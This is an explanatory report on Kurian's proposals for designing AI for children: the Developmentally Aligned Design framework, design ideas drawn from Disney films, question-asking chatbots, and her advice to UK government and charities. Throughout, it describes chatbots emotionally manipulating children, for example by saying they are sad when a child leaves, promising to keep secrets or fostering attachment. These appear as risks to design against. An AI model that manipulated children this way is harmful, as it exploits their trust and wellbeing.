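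The pattern is similar elsewhere. *Gen Alpha's AI shadow* (Anuradha PS, 2026) cites a UNICEF analysis of 10 countries in which at least 20 million children had used AI, over 2 million of them for guidance on personal matters. In the United States, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Developers who design only for the permitted ages will therefore miss many of the children Kurian has in mind.

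None of these surveys measured harm. The charity Internet Matters called the long-term effects of chatbots on children's development and wellbeing unknown in its *Me Myself AI Report* (2025). *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper from the regulator Ofcom, considered risks that build up over a relationship, beyond any single harmful message. A child might come to rely on a chatbot for reassurance without ever receiving a reply that a filter would block. Researchers would need to follow real children and their conversations over time to find out how common this is.

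## What has Kurian proposed since 2025, and who has sought the advice?

In her 2024 paper on the empathy gap, Kurian gave adults 28 questions to ask about a new AI tool. Since 2025 she has concentrated on how developers should build such tools. She has published a general framework for fitting AI to children, six design ideas from Disney films, and a proposal for chatbots that help children reason. She developed these from existing research and the films, not from trials with children. She has also advised a UK government team, UNICEF and two charities. The clearest public result of this advice is a guide for parents.

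### Developmentally Aligned Design

Kurian introduced Developmentally Aligned Design (DAD) in a 2025 article for the journal *AI, Brain and Child*. That September she summarised it for NORRAG, a Geneva-based education policy network. She based DAD on "developmentally appropriate practice", the long-established principle that teachers of young children should match their methods to what the children can do. Kurian wants AI developers to do the same, because most AI tools are designed for users with an adult's attention span, reasoning and emotional control.

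AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making AI follow human values. Kurian's "developmental alignment" means fitting AI to the ways children see, think and grow. A chatbot could achieve the first without the second. For example, it could answer a five-year-old who asks why the moon changes shape with three honest, accurate paragraphs that the child could not follow.

Kurian treats the science of child development as an ethical guide in its own right. However, facts about development cannot settle ethical questions alone. Researchers can show that young children readily believe a machine has feelings, but concluding that companies should not exploit this requires a value judgement. Kurian makes that judgement, so her framework also depends on ordinary ethical principles, such as avoiding harm.

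The framework has four parts. **Perceptual fit** means matching images, sounds and pace to a child's senses. For example, a reading app should recognize a toddler's "wabbit" as "rabbit" and include pauses to protect the child's attention. Kurian cites research that links fast digital media with later attention problems and weaker working memory. The link may not be causal, since children who already struggle to concentrate may prefer faster media.

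**Cognitive scaffolding** means setting tasks that a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the range of such tasks the "zone of proximal development". A maths app might break a problem into smaller steps, offer fewer hints as the child improves, and raise the difficulty only after the child has mastered the current level.

**Interface simplicity** means limiting menu depth and the number of options on screen, and always giving the child a way back to a "home" screen. Kurian considers this a matter of fairness, because complicated menus put children with less developed working memory at a disadvantage. Developers would still have to test to find the right limits for each age.

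**Relational integrity** restricts how an AI system may influence a child emotionally. This part is the closest to Kurian's work on the empathy gap. The system should introduce itself with words such as "I'm a computer helper, not a person", and should never say "I'm sad when you leave". Kurian also wants time limits on sessions, and procedures for handling personal disclosures so that the AI does not replace a safe adult.

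Kurian wants developers to apply these principles to the training data, the model, the interface and the audit. The rule against sad goodbyes can illustrate all four stages:

1. **Training data:** developers filter out manipulative language.
2. **Model:** they train the model to end conversations without appealing to the child's sympathy.
3. **Interface:** when the session reaches its time limit, the child sees a plain goodbye message.
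4. **Audit:** after release, reviewers check conversations with children for manipulative phrases.

Kurian herself describes only the filtering and the audit. The two middle steps are examples of what her rule would require. Filtering alone would not be enough, because a language model can produce sentences that were not in its training data.

### Six ideas from Disney films

In *Designing Child-Friendly AI Interfaces*, Kurian (2025) looked for design ideas in 52 films from Disney's main animation studio, about 70 hours of footage. She posted the study in April 2025 and later published it in the *International Journal of Child-Computer Interaction*. She reasoned that animators have spent decades learning how to hold young children's attention and make emotions clear to them, while designers of AI for children are still working out good practice.

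Kurian used thematic analysis, labelling scenes and grouping the labels much as she had done with interviews in her first study. She based her first categories on earlier research on children's technology and on watching 15 films, revised them, and applied them to all 52. She also noted how a scene might translate into a design. When a sidekick comforted a hero, for example, she considered how an AI assistant might respond to a frustrated child.

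She interpreted the themes mainly through psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of developmental stages. According to Piaget, children aged about 2 to 7 can think in symbols but depend heavily on what they see and hear, and those aged 7 to 11 reason more logically about concrete things. The study covers ages 2 to 11 but focuses mainly on children under 8.

| Suggestion | Example from Disney | Possible use in AI |
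|---|---|---|
| Show emotions clearly | Cinderella cries large tears | Slow, obvious gestures, with pauses for the child to take them in |
| Use sound as a guide | A ticking clock warns of the crocodile in *Peter Pan* | A harp sound before story time |
| Match sound to image | Gentle music and firelight follow the wolf attack in *Beauty and the Beast* | A smiling character with a warm voice |
| Make the AI a sidekick | Olaf, the snowman in *Frozen*, is helpful but clumsy | A partner that admits mistakes |
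| Support pretend play | Ariel imagines the human world in *The Little Mermaid* | Stories that the child and the AI invent together |
| Keep a predictable structure | A wish, a setback and a happy ending | The same order of greeting, goal, activity and recap each time |

Many of these suggestions add sound and movement, but Kurian does not think they conflict with simplicity if the effects work together and help the child understand. For instance, she recommends short sounds at important moments and advises against constant background music.

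The study is a good source of ideas but weak evidence that they work. Kurian chose successful films and did not compare them with less successful ones, so she could not tell which techniques helped children understand the films and which Disney merely happened to use. Her six themes also closely match the categories she began with. She showed early themes to a group that included child development specialists, and a colleague reviewed samples of her coding, but she acknowledged that another analyst might have emphasised different things.

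She also acknowledged that Disney's style carries Western assumptions, that some neurodivergent children may find exaggerated emotions overwhelming, and that a 9- or 10-year-old may find a cute sidekick patronising.

Pretend play carries a more serious risk. Kurian suggests that when a child says something unexpected, the AI could keep the game going with a phrase like "That's a great idea! Let's try it!" But she warns that a game about flying could end with a child jumping off a chair. To use the phrase safely, the AI would have to recognise dangerous ideas, and in 2024 she described misunderstanding children as a weakness of AI.

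### Chatbots that ask before they answer

Kurian's undated poster *Designing Minds in Dialogue* applies the idea of scaffolding to conversation. The poster lists Warwick as her university, so it probably dates from after July 2024, when she was still at Cambridge. She is concerned that chatbots built to answer quickly may make children up to age 8 passive while they are still learning to reason.

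Her alternative adapts "sustained shared thinking", a teaching approach in which an adult helps a young child explore an idea through open questions. She divides it into three parts, the "3C" framework:

- **Co-construction:** the chatbot builds on what the child has said and brings in other people, with questions such as "What does your friend think?"
- **Challenge:** it stretches the child's thinking by asking for reasons, gently pointing out contradictions, or asking what would have happened if something had been different.
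- **Curiosity:** it asks for the child's own guess and allows time to think before offering an explanation.

If a child asked why a toy boat floats, such a chatbot might ask what the child thinks would happen to a stone, then suggest trying both in the bath with a parent. Involving a parent or friend could also make the child less likely to treat the chatbot as the only companion worth talking to.

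Kurian calls the proposal conceptual. The research behind it is about human dialogue, where a teacher can see when a child is interested, tired or frustrated. A chatbot that misjudges this could answer a simple request with an irritating quiz. Developers would also need to make exceptions for urgent questions. For example, a child who asks whether a berry is safe to eat should be told at once to leave it alone and find an adult.

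### Can a sidekick be lovable without encouraging attachment?

The Disney study is in tension with relational integrity. Kurian recommends a warm, expressive companion, but she also wants developers to prevent children from becoming too attached to AI. For example, she suggests that a sidekick could tell a struggling child, "I used to get stuck here too." Software has no such past, so the line invites the child to imagine one. She also hopes an interface can offer a digital "secure base", a term psychologists use for a caregiver who makes a child feel safe enough to explore.

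Kurian proposes "selective anthropomorphism". The character can have expressive eyes, gestures and quirks, but it should occasionally remind the child that it is not alive or sentient. She points out that Disney's non-human characters are endearing without pretending to be human.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Olaf knows he is a snowman but still loves his friends in the story, so a child could learn from him that something can be non-human and have real feelings. Kurian wants the reminders to prevent this belief. A chatbot can also reply every time a child tells it a secret, which Olaf cannot do from a screen.

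Kurian also argues that a fallible AI sidekick is safer than an all-knowing AI teacher, because a bad reply does more harm to a child who regards the AI as an authority. This is a good reason to discourage children from believing that the AI is always right. But a child who doubts a sidekick's arithmetic may still confide in it, and Kurian worried in 2024 about children confiding in chatbots.

Much therefore depends on whether the reminders work. Gökçe Şahin, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich, cites Kurian in support of reminding children that they are using a tool. Şahin also points to a 2026 article by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, "Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky". Such a reminder might make a lonely child feel rejected, for example. In a 2025 paper in the proceedings of ACM's conference on conversational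 interfaces (*CUI '25*), Theodore Cheng describes growing evidence that one-off disclaimers are largely ineffective. Cheng proposes making disclaimers part of the conversation, much as Kurian does.

Kurian's suggested reminder, "I'm a computer helper, not a person", uses the word "I", but whether chatbots should say "I" to children is unsettled. *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?* (Hills and Henkel, November 2026) discussed whether the word makes children more likely to form unhealthy relationships with educational chatbots.

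In "Designing Child-Safe Conversational AI", a five-page paper in the same ACM proceedings, Kurian discusses three dilemmas: safety against engagement, personalisation against privacy, and autonomy against protection. She considers them lasting trade-offs that designers must judge case by case, together with the people affected.

The appealing sidekick is an example of the conflict between safety and engagement. A sidekick that adapts to a child also raises the privacy problem, because it needs information about the child. In the Disney study, Kurian suggests that it could remember what happened earlier in a session without building a long-term profile. This would protect privacy, but it would not help the auditors in her DAD framework, who need records of children's conversations.

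### What researchers have tested with children

Kurian's DAD framework, Disney suggestions, 3C proposal and three dilemmas all remain conceptual. She says the Disney ideas still need testing with children in working AI products, and that the study is part of a larger project that uses several research methods.

Other researchers have tested some of what Kurian proposes. Kurian cites research finding that children who repeatedly watched the same episode of the American television programme *Blue's Clues* became more engaged and understood it better. This supports using a predictable structure, though watching television differs from talking to a chatbot. In a 2017 study by Sun and colleagues, children aged 4 to 10 enjoyed making up stories with a robot, but a hidden person was controlling it, so the study does not show that an AI system could manage the activity alone.

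Carter and colleagues found in 2016 that children aged 4 to 10 disliked animated characters with enlarged heads, a popular style. Kurian herself reports this result, which is a good reason not to assume that what animators favour will suit children.

Greater engagement also does not guarantee more learning. In the ACM proceedings, Baradari and colleagues describe an AI tutor that adjusted its replies based on 24 participants' brain activity. The tutor increased their engagement but made no significant difference to their short-term learning. The study was small and did not focus on children, but it suggests that researchers should measure learning directly.

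A useful test of Kurian's ideas would compare two versions of one tutor that differ only in that one has a sidekick's personality. Researchers could measure what children learned, whether they believed the tutor had feelings, and whether they would tell it a secret before telling an adult. If children learned more from the sidekick but were no more likely to believe it had feelings or to tell it a secret first, selective anthropomorphism would have much stronger support.

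### Advice to government, UNICEF and charities

Kurian gave advice to the UK government's Open Innovation Team for use in the Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI, according to her CSaP profile. The team works with outside experts on policy and helps the department with AI in schools. In 2025, Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson announced that the team would help investigate how technology could improve teachers' workload and pupils' results, according to the government news story *Open Innovation Team's AI work at the Department for Education*.

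The standards are for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges in England. The Department for Education first published them on 22 January 2025 and last updated them on 19 January 2026 (*Generative AI*, 2025). The department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

These subjects are close to Kurian's, but this does not show she influenced them. Her profile leaves out what the team asked, when she advised it, and which version of the standards her advice concerned. The standards' table of contents lists no acknowledgements section. According to Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, many of the updates reflect discussions with students in a consultation called "GenAI in Education: Have Your Say".

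The Education Secretary also referred to experts when presenting the update. In the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister warned that AI imitating human social cues, "a machine in human's clothing", could lead children to trust and confide in it too much. Kurian had made the same argument in 2024, but other researchers share the concern, and the minister did not name the experts.

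The standards may change again. The department planned a public consultation for autumn 2026, according to AI in Education at Oxford University's *Call for Submissions* (2026), which invited examples to illustrate the existing standards. A published response to that consultation would be easier to trace than private advice.

Sources give less detail about Kurian's other public advice. The CSaP profile also lists UNICEF's AI Governance Panel, but gives no details of what the panel asked or how it used her answer. For the NSPCC, the Internet Matters biography gives only the subject, child safety and AI. According to the biography, she also led policy briefs for the Inter-Agency Network for Education in Emergencies and co-wrote reports on childhood inequality and adversity for the World Bank and the charity Plan International. That work is closer to her earlier research on poverty and schooling.

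Kurian's contribution to Internet Matters is much easier to establish, because the charity names her as the author of its guide to judging whether an AI tool is safe for a child. In the guide, she turns the empathy gap and DAD into five checks for parents:

- whether the AI makes clear that it is not human
- whether its language suits the child's age
- whether the child can use it easily
- whether it protects the child's privacy and emotional safety
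- whether its designers keep improving it

Kurian suggests that parents try a chatbot before their child does, and treat it as a warning sign if the chatbot says it "feels sad" or promises to keep secrets. They can then watch the child use a demonstration version to see whether the child gets lost. She also recommends staying nearby while younger children use AI and asking them afterwards whether anything confused them. Parents can do most of this without technical knowledge, but a short trial may miss problems that appear only in long conversations.

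Her advice on sensitive subjects is harder to apply. In the guide from Internet Matters, Kurian says an AI tool should filter or refuse personal questions about matters such as abuse and self-harm, and pass the conversation to a human when necessary. A refusal alone could leave a distressed child with no help. She also says parents should be able to read records or summaries of their child's conversations. This would protect many children but could endanger a child who has told a chatbot about abuse by a parent.
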